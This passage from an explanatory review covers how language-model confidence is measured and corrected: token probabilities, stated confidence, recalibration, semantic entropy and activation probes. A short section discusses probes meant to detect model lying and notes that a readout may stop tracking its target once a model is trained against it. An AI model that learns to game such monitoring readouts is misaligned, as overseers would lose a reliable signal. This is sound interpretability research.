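| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 |

The researchers also ran the post-trained models without the chat format (the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's) to find what caused the higher errors. Post-training alone raised the ECE by an average of 13 percentage points, and the chat format added about 3 more.

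These results are for single-letter answers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) studied numerical answers that models give after writing out their reasoning. It tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematical word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard (GSM8K problems with larger numbers).

Qwen3-4B answered 93.8% of GSM8K problems correctly, and the probability of its final-answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062, which equals the share of wrong answers. On GSMHard, accuracy fell to 70.1% and the ECE rose to 0.298, again almost exactly the error rate. Assigning 100% confidence to every answer would produce the same pattern, so the final-answer probability must have been close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. The low ECE on GSM8K therefore reflects only the model's high accuracy.

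In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice commonsense questions and on deciding whether a prompt was safe or unsafe. They sampled 64 responses to each question. Depending on the model and task, the final decision had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses.

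Yaldiz and colleagues suspected that the last token only copies the conclusion of the reasoning before it. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to the new decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. Reasoning about a different question is an unusual input, and they tested only one family of small models. Still, the result suggests that this probability reflects how likely the answer is to be the conclusion of the preceding text, rather than how likely it is to be correct.

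The probabilities of the reasoning tokens may indicate correctness better than the probability of the last token. Ma and colleagues found that averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than using only the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.053. The average probability tended to rise during responses that ended in a correct answer and to fall during the others.

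A model's average confidence can stay nearly the same when problems get much harder. Llama-3.2-3B answered 77.5% of GSM8K problems correctly, with an ECE of 0.124, and 25.8% of GSMHard problems, with an ECE of 0.636. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 0.90 on GSM8K and 0.89 on GSMHard. A user would then have seen almost the same average confidence on both sets, although the model was right three times as often on GSM8K.

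### Ranking answers with small models

Ma and colleagues measured calibration error but not AUROC, so their results don't show how well these averages rank answers. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) measured this ranking for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring each answer by the average log probability of its tokens. The AUROC was 0.65 to 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions with ten options, and 0.72 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions.

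For comparison, Nguyen trained classifiers on 1,000 labelled examples per model to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The classifiers scored 0.64 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, so log-probability was clearly better for only one of the three models. On TriviaQA, without retraining, they scored 0.51 to 0.56, which is close to chance. Nguyen explains that the classifiers had learned what easy questions look like in MMLU-Pro, while log-probability comes from the model's own answer and needs no training set. The classifiers were simple logistic regressions, so a stronger classifier might transfer better. A language model graded most of the MMLU-Pro answers, and two such graders disagreed on 13% of a small sample.

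A confidence score with an AUROC near 0.7 can add little in practice. Nguyen simulated a system that sends the questions with the lowest confidence scores to a larger model. The small models were right on 35.8% of MMLU-Pro, and the larger model on 78.7%. Sending the least certain 40% of questions to the larger model raised accuracy to 55.8%. Sending a random 40% would have raised it to about 53%, so the confidence score contributed only about 3 points of the 20-point gain.

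To get a number between 0 and 1, Nguyen applies a fixed formula to the average log-probability $\bar\ell$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2\bar\ell + 3)}}$$

An average token log-probability of −0.1 becomes 0.94, while the geometric mean of the same token probabilities is 0.90. Both scores rank answers in the same order. Nguyen notes that the constants 2 and 3 don't affect the AUROC and matter only for choosing a cutoff. A screen that showed "94%" would therefore display a figure that nobody had checked against how often such answers are correct.

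### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A developer can prompt the model for a confidence level instead of reading token probabilities. The level given in the model's response is called verbalized confidence.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), compared token probabilities with stated confidence in nine models on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination. They asked each model for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The set included GPT-4o but no Claude or Gemini models, because those services did not return token probabilities at the time.

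The models typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100, even when their answers were wrong. As a predictor of correctness, stated confidence had AUROCs from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The probability of the answer letter was a better predictor for every model, with AUROCs from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o. It was less useful for small models on Chinese questions, with AUROCs of only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

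Calibration varied much more between models. On a variant of the ECE in which each bin holds the same number of predictions, the error was below 10% for GPT-4o but above 40% for Phi-3-Mini. For GPT-4o, the Brier score was almost the same for the token probability (0.09) and the stated confidence (0.10). The large advantage of token probabilities over stated confidence is therefore mainly in ranking.

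Token probabilities can still mislead when taken at face value. For GPT-4o, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was a token probability that rounds to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time, and answers below it 66% of the time. A hospital could use this cutoff to select answers for review, but a doctor who saw "97%" would be unlikely to realize that the answer was in the less accurate group.

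*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found another problem with asking models for their confidence, which is that they report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. It presented the same answer either as the assistant's message or as part of the user's message, and stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher in the first case across the six models. When the models used verbal labels such as "high", which were converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points.

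The test also included P(True), a score from Kadavath and colleagues that measures how much probability the model gives to "True" when judging a proposed answer to a question. This score also comes from token probabilities, but it still rose by 16 points for the model's own answers. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the ECE for all three methods, by 10 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 26 for verbal labels.

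P(True) had a lower ECE than the stated percentage for all six post-trained models in chat format. The stated percentages had very high ECEs, between 0.41 and 0.71, partly because the models had to rate all four options of each question. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that always answered "100%" would get an ECE of 0.75. The error would be smaller if the models rated only the answer they had chosen, which is what people usually ask about.

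### Why published comparisons disagree

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are the better signal. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' probabilities, while Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities were better for less common questions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the way researchers read a token score can by itself reverse such a comparison.

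The study used five open post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, giving 20 combinations. For each question, it kept the model's short answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was correct. The only change was in how the token score was read. This score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

The prompt made the largest difference. Kim and Kang first calculated each answer's token score after a prompt containing only the question and "Answer:". They then calculated it after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and a probability. The average score rose from 0.15 to 0.73, and the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so on average it beat the token score in the first case and lost in the second. The signal with the better AUROC changed in 8 of the 20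 combinations, counting only statistically clear results, and the signal with the better ECE also changed in 8.

The average ECE of the token score was 0.31 with both prompts, but the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Reporting only the ECE would hide this difference.

Most of the improvement in ranking came from the instruction to give only a short answer, and the request for a probability hardly changed the ranking. A likely reason is that the same answer can be worded in several ways, which split its probability, as in the "Paris" and "It's Paris" example. After a bare question, an assistant would often begin with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability even if it is correct. The instruction removes much of this uncertainty about wording. This explanation also fits the results with multiple-choice letters, where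 changing the prompt made little difference for four of the five models. Bentegeac and colleagues used letters and read their probabilities in the original prompt, so their comparison is less exposed to this problem.

Researchers can also mistakenly use the probability of the dataset's reference answer instead of the probability of the model's own answer, which is the one they marked right or wrong. With the original prompt, this mistake lowered the average score from 0.73 to 0.27. It also raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.76 to 0.78, which makes the token score look better than it is. A deployed system could not use such a score, because it would already need the correct answer.

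How the tokens were combined had a smaller effect on these short answers. Using only the first token changed the difference in ECE between the two signals by about 0.05. The choice matters more for long answers, as the gap between answer tokens and whole responses in the mathematics results shows. The marking rule matters too. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a listed answer, accuracy fell by about 11 points because correct answers in a different form now counted as wrong. This moved the comparison after the bare question by 0.18 in favour of the token score, because its low values were now closer to the accuracy.

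Kim and Kang also checked twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen different scores. For four of the scores, the papers did not fully state the prompt used to measure them. Six of the others came from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five from one that did. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they counted how often an answer came up in ten samples. The claims that stated confidence is better calibrated and that token probability is better calibrated may therefore both correctly describe what the researchers measured.

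### Recalibration with labelled examples

Most studies find overconfidence, which a developer can correct if its size is predictable. Temperature scaling is the simplest method. The developer tries different temperatures on held-out questions with known answers and keeps the one with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the correct answers. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the temperature chosen for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K was 1.82, which reduced the ECE of the answer tokens from 0.166 to 0.080. On GSMHard, the temperature was 2.37, and the ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.091.

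Temperature scaling requires the logits of every option, including those the model didn't choose. It can't change which option ranks first on a question, but it can change which questions have the highest confidence. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.42 and almost 0. At a temperature of 2, the top probability drops to 0.46 for the first question but only to 0.54 for the second. Temperature scaling also can't push the top option below an equal share, which is 0.5 with two options, even if the model is right less often than that.

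Platt scaling removes this limit by adding an offset. It converts the raw score $p$ into log-odds, then fits a slope $a$ and an offset $b$ on labelled answers:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a z + b)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Ma and colleagues adjusted P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, by fitting a slope and an offset to its log-odds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the slope and offset were 0.53 and 0.48 on GSM8K, and 0.57 and −1.74 on GSMHard. A raw score of 95% therefore becomes 88% for a GSM8K problem and 48% for a GSMHard problem.

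Both methods assume that the correction follows a certain curve. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected one. The developer sorts the labelled answers by raw score and merges neighbours wherever accuracy would otherwise fall as the score rises. If five answers in ascending order are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the second and third become one group with an accuracy of 50%. The corrected scores are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With few labels, the method can give scores of 0 or 1 based on only one or two answers, which is too few to trust.

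Isotonic regression usually did better than temperature scaling in the mathematics tests, which had thousands of labels for GSM8K and several hundred for each of the other sets. It reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens on GSMHard to 0.064. Guo and colleagues found the opposite in the older image tests. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 5.0% after isotonic regression and 1.3% after temperature scaling. The better method therefore depends on the shape of the errors.

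Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples often brought a large improvement, especially on the harder problems. Harder problems help more because the sample contains more mistakes. About 32 of 50 random GSMHard answers by Llama-3.1-8B are wrong, compared with only about 3 of 50 GSM8K answers by Qwen3-4B, which is too few to show much about how accuracy varies with the score.

A correction fitted to one set of answers can make calibration much worse on another. When Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Llama's GSM8K answers and applied it to GSMHard, the ECE fell by 0.21. Fitting it on GSMHard and applying it to GSM8K raised the ECE by 0.19, because a correction for hard problems makes the scores on easy ones too low. The largest increase came from applying Qwen's GSM8K correction to Llama's answers to the same problems, which raised the ECE by 0.46, from 0.17.

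Scores need a new correction when the prompt changes, even if the answers stay the same. Kim and Kang fitted corrections to scores from one prompt and applied them to scores from the other. The Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted to the prompt that produced the scores in all 20 combinations, whichever prompt they started from. A company that edits its chatbot's instructions may therefore have to repeat the calibration, even if it keeps the same model.

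Recalibration doesn't fix confidence scores that rank answers poorly. Isotonic regression lowered Qwen3-4B's ECE on GSM8K from 0.062 to 0.019, but a user who sees about 94% beside almost every answer still can't tell which ones are wrong.

### Repeated samples

One way to get new information is to let the model answer several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues did this in 2024 in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method draws about ten answers to the same question. A second language model checks pairs of answers to see whether each implies the other, and the software puts those that do into one group. It then calculates how widely the probability is spread over the groups $c$:

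$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Answers with the same meaning form one group, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, as in the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues. If each group's share of the answers serves as its probability, the semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean the same, 0.33 when nine name Paris and one names Lyon, and 1.03 when the answers split five, three and two.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping responses by meaning and 0.70 for P(True). Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, but generating ten responses takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, which Bentegeac and colleagues consider impractical for clinics. Mistakes in grouping the responses can also distort the result.

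A more basic limit is that semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's sampled answers. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it ten times, the entropy is 0 even though the answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and exclude consistent errors from its scope. The entropy is also not a probability of being correct. To display a percentage, a developer has to fit a conversion on labelled examples, which has the same transfer problems.

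### Training that rewards calibration

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so this reward doesn't directly discourage overconfidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a different reward in 2025, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model states a confidence $q$ with its answer and loses the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome:

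$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, stating a confidence of 1.0 earns an average reward of 0.20, while stating 0.6 earns 0.36, the highest possible average. This reward improves the model's verbalized confidence but doesn't reward calibration in the answer's token probabilities.

Yaldiz and colleagues trained the token probability itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning can only favour responses that the model already produces, and almost none of the model's sampled responses had a moderate final probability, so they added a separate loss for the decision token. This loss pushes the token's probability towards 1 when the response is correct, and pushes all options towards equal probability when it is wrong. It never pushes the chosen option below an equal share, so the decision should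 still match the reasoning.

On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-1.7B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 24.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 16.0% with the added loss, with accuracy of about 74% in both cases. This was the largest improvement in the study. Qwen3-4B lost almost 3 points of accuracy on the same questions. Training on the correct answer letters with cross-entropy, without written reasoning, gave lower ECE, between 6% and 9%, but lower accuracy for the smallest and largest models.

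The added loss would leave some overconfidence even if training worked perfectly. If the model gets a certain kind of safe-or-unsafe decision right 60% of the time, the target for its chosen option averages 0.8, because the target is 1 when the choice is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. A model that minimised this loss would therefore show 80% confidence in those decisions. The method may make differences in confidence between answers more useful, but the confidence values would still need recalibration.

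### What a corrected number refers to

A recalibrated score is a fitted estimate, not a raw internal number. Llama's raw P(True) of 95% is the model's own output. The 88% and 48% that Platt scaling produces from it also depend on which problems the researchers labelled, how they marked the answers and which curve they fitted. The estimate can be a more honest signal than the raw number because someone has compared it with outcomes. But it describes past answers with similar scores, so it would be wrong to call it "the model's internal confidence".

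An accurate label would state what the number measures and which questions it was measured on, for example "answers with this score were correct in 88% of our test questions on school mathematics". Users could then see when the number may not apply to their own question.

Calibration error and AUROC can't show how a reader will interpret a probability. Bentegeac and colleagues recommend token probabilities as an alternative to stated confidence in medicine, but leave to future work how to display them so that health professionals can interpret them. In their benchmark, GPT-4o's answers below the cutoff were right 66% of the time, but the benchmark didn't test whether a doctor who sees "97%" would check the answer or accept it.

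## Confidence read from hidden activations

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability it assigns to its final answer is often close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The model computes that probability from its activations, which typically contain thousands of numbers at each layer and position. Researchers look for a better confidence signal in these activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them.

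### How researchers build a correctness probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, followed the usual procedure. They asked a model questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", and saved the activation $h$ from one layer at one token of each response. They labelled each response 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. They then fitted a linear classifier, for which most researchers use logistic regression. This method finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best predict the labels:

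$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If an activation had only two values, 3 and 1, and the fitted weights were 0.5 and −0.3 with an offset of 0.4, the sum would be 1.6 and the probe's output would be 0.83. Researchers use a separate set of validation questions to choose the layer, then report results on questions not used for fitting the probe or choosing the layer.

How well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe on the last token of the response had an AUROC of 0.71, while a probe on the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence, reached 0.85. More complex classifiers don't seem to help. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of classifier, each trained on 600 examples, and found that logistic regression gave the best calibration, while small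 neural networks increased the calibration error in every subject area.

Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, a proper loss, so its output tends to match how often the label is 1 among examples like those in the training set. The output is therefore a probability that the label is 1, and its meaning depends on how the researchers assigned the labels.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains probes to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question differ widely in meaning, that is, whether semantic entropy is high. An output of 0.8 therefore means an 80% chance of such disagreement, not an 80% chance that the answer is wrong.

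*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and labelled it as supported or not, and items with too little evidence counted as hallucinated. In a test with 904 planted errors, this process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items, so a probe that predicted the labels perfectly would repeat these mistakes.

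Some probes produce a score that, like semantic entropy, can rank questions but isn't a probability. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations for questions that a model answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The score is an activation's position along this direction.

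### Early claims and the replies to them

Azaria and Mitchell drew attention to this approach in 2023 with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. According to *MultiHaluDet* (2026), their method, SAPLMA, trains a classifier on statements labelled true or false, using the last layer's activation at the last token. The title overstates what such an experiment can show, because a classifier that predicts whether a statement is true does not measure an intention to deceive.

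Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a direction for truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's outputs for the two statements, training minimises the average of

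$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. The second term prevents the probe from giving every statement 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 have a loss of zero.

This method's weakness is that other properties besides truth also switch between the two statements. Suppose each prompt mentions what a character named Alice thinks. A probe that outputs 1 for the statement Alice agrees with and 0 for the other also has a loss of zero, even when Alice is wrong. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) argued that unsupervised methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent, which need not be knowledge. Burns and colleagues remove the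 most obvious difference, the wording of "yes" and "no", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that their method then assumes the next most prominent feature is the right one.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that they often failed on simple negations. A truth probe should give different outputs for "Vienna is in Austria" and "Vienna is not in Austria". If it doesn't, it has probably learned something that only coincided with truth in the training sentences. One remedy is to train the probe on more varied statements, including negated ones, as Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler did in *Truth is Universal* (2024).

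### Control tasks and simpler explanations

A probe can also succeed because of what it learns during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this, originally for probes that predict grammar. They gave every word a random label, so that "love" might always count as category 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can only do well by memorizing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

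$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control task}}$$

A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 92% on the control task would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy would reveal little about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that on one grammar task, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises this control task as unlike real language, because "love" always has the same label in the task but can be a noun or a verb in English.

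The more pressing concern with correctness probes is that they may detect something simple that goes along with correct answers, such as a short question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested this on 444 programming tasks. Prompt length alone predicted whether the model's code would pass, with an AUROC of 0.657. The researchers then removed the part of each activation that prompt length could explain linearly. A probe trained on the rest still had an AUROC of 0.881.

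A harder test is to compare a probe with a classifier that uses only the visible text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained such a classifier on eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or went back on a step. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.77 for one with 8 billion, while the probe reached 0.81 for both. Combining the probe's score with the text features worked better than using the text features alone, so the activations contained extra information, but much less than comparing the probe with chance would suggest.

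The gap was larger in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which predicted from the prompt and the first 48 tokens whether the eventual answer would be correct. The AUROC was 0.758 for a probe, 0.641 for a text classifier and 0.515 for token log-probabilities. The test included only 45 incorrect answers, so these figures are rather uncertain.

### Probes against token probabilities

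Token probabilities take almost no effort to obtain, while a probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations. A probe is therefore only worth using if it does better than token probabilities on the same answers. The table shows AUROCs from three studies that made this comparison, nearly all of them measured on TriviaQA.

| Study | Model | Questions | Token score | Linear probe |
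|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Roy and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Roy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.95 |
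| Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 |

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports the negative results. Token probabilities beat the probe in all five of its models with at least 410 million parameters. The abstract reports a largest gap of 0.157, but the largest gap calculated from the results table is 0.101.

Roy and colleagues may have put their probes at a disadvantage. They had 500 questions and trained on about 400 at a time, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed about 2,560 examples for their simpler kind of probe to reach full performance. Roy and colleagues also took activations only from before the response and from its first few tokens, which may miss the token that completes the answer. Even so, a developer with a few hundred labelled questions would probably do better with token probabilities than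 with a probe.

Probes have a clearer advantage in long answers. Obeso and colleagues found that token scores that worked well on trivia were much weaker on LongFact, whose prompts ask for many specific details. This is probably because a long text allows a much wider choice of wording and topic. On HealthBench, a set of medical prompts they had not used for training, the linear probe for the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the best token score.

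These probes still make many mistakes. On LongFact, at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported items, the linear probe for the larger model found 65% of the hallucinated ones. Adding small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to the model's layers raised this to 72%. But the adapters change the activations, so the score no longer comes from the original model. When Obeso and colleagues used such a probe to stop doubtful answers, achieving a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also blocked about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

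Probes also did better than answer-token probabilities with models that reason before answering. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on the activation between the written reasoning and the answer. For Qwen3-14B, the probability of the answer tokens had an average AUROC of 0.59 on three sets of factual questions that the probe had not been trained on. The probe scored 0.91 on one of these sets and 0.83 on another. This fits Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that the final token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning.

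### New kinds of questions

Like a recalibration curve, a probe adjusts to the share of correct answers in its training data, so its confidence estimates may be too high on much harder questions.

Xi and colleagues trained their probe only on TriviaQA and compared its ECE with that of the confidence written in the model's response. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Correct answers | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
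|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe transfers unusually well. When Xi and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence on TriviaQA with isotonic regression, its average ECE on the other three sets was 0.274, compared with about 0.056 for the probe. But the probe's ECE of 0.075 on SimpleQA is less impressive because only 6.6% of answers there were right. If the probe erred only towards overconfidence, its average output was about 14%, roughly twice the true rate. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, the probe could still rank answers by how likely they were to be right, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

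Commercial services rarely give customers access to activations, so Xi and colleagues also used the probe to teach a model to state its confidence in its responses. They replaced the confidence levels in the model's sampled responses with the probe's scores, then trained a base model on the edited responses. The average ECE of stated confidence on the three other question sets fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

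Other studies found much weaker transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on TriviaQA too, but took the activation at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Their probes were slightly worse on TriviaQA than classifiers that used only the text of the question, but much better on new factual topics, such as people's birth years. On GSM8K's math word problems, the probes were close to chance. The probe by Xi and colleagues could still rank answers to math problems, perhaps because it was applied after the reasoning, while an activation taken before the response can't reflect how the reasoning will turn out.

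Orgad and colleagues ran the broadest test, training probes on each of ten datasets and applying them to the others. Most combinations had an AUROC above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general truth signal, because the probes rarely did better on new datasets than token scores, which need no training. The scoring was also generous, since a probe that tended to rank answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, was counted as 0.7. Transfer worked between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have separate signals for different skills.

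Kossen and colleagues expected probes trained on semantic entropy to transfer better than probes trained on correctness, because semantic entropy describes the model's own behaviour. On the tasks used for training, the two kinds of probe were about equally good at detecting errors. On other tasks, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 10 points higher, though repeated sampling was still more accurate. *PARALLAX* (2026) contradicts this result. In its tests of 22 detection methods, supervised probes, including SAPLMA, did better than chance on responses the models had just generated, but all methods without correctness labels, including semantic entropy probes, were near chance. The two studies used different questions and models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

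A good overall AUROC may not show how much a probe relies on the kind of task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used probes to detect whether answers based on retrieved documents agreed with those documents. The AUROC was 0.894 over all tasks together but 0.859 when averaged over the individual tasks. Hallucinations were more common in some tasks than in others, so a probe could raise its overall AUROC just by recognising the task. The probe's calibration error reached 0.121 on one task.

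### What a decodable signal shows about the model

Orgad and colleagues have some evidence for a version of the claim that a successful probe reveals what a model "really believes" about its answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, such as those where the model mostly gave one wrong answer but occasionally the right one. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still produce a wrong one.

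The size of this gain depends partly on how Xi and colleagues grouped the questions. When most of the sampled answers to a question are the same wrong answer, choosing the most common answer always fails, so no other method can do worse. Across all questions, they found that choosing by probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer. Their probe mainly separated questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B.

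A probe can predict whether a model's answer is correct from the question's subject alone, without detecting how confident the model is in that answer. An observer could similarly predict a student's test results knowing only that the student is good at geography and poor at chemistry. The probe also handles misconceptions poorly. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, the probe still gave those answers an average score of 0.67.

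The activations don't have to come from the model that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, a second model only processed the finished text, and probes on its activations reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Obeso and colleagues found that a detector built on one model was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 worse on other models' text than on its own. At least part of what these probes detect must therefore come from the text and the reading model's knowledge, not from the internal state of the model that wrote it.

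Some activations may still represent something like a belief, but a researcher who claims this would need to show that the signal stays consistent when a statement is reworded or negated, and that it affects what the model does. Kossen and colleagues provided some relevant evidence by giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the probe's typical output fell from about 0.9 as the model's answers became more consistent. The probe wasn't trained on such passages, so this is good evidence that it tracks uncertainty, though it doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

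Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causes, because a network can compute something that later layers ignore. To test for a cause, researchers can change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes, a method called steering. Roy and colleagues did this in seven models with six steering strengths, at one layer and just before the first token of the response. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

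Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only be correlated with errors, or that their way of steering may have been too crude. A third possibility is that the model never learned the facts it got wrong. Changing its activations couldn't then produce those facts, but the model could still use a signal of uncertainty to decide whether to answer. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions for whether a model recognises a name, and changing these affected whether the model answered or declined. Correcting errors is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses such a signal.

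If a probe's score predicts errors on the relevant questions, it is useful in a confidence display even if the model ignores the signal the probe reads, as long as the display presents the score as an estimate from a separately trained classifier. If the display presents the score as the reason for an answer, the developer needs evidence that the signal influenced the answer.

A probe also works only with the model and layer it was trained on, and the settings can matter too. When Xi and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, they had to choose a different layer for one of their two models. Any readout may also stop tracking its target once a model is trained against that readout.

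## Tests of attention maps, saliency maps and internal features

To test whether an internal number was the reason for an answer, researchers change the input or the network and check whether the explanation and the output change together as they should. They might delete a highlighted word from the input, or change an activation or attention weight inside the network. They can also replace the network's trained parameters with random ones, which ruins its answers and should therefore change any explanation of them.

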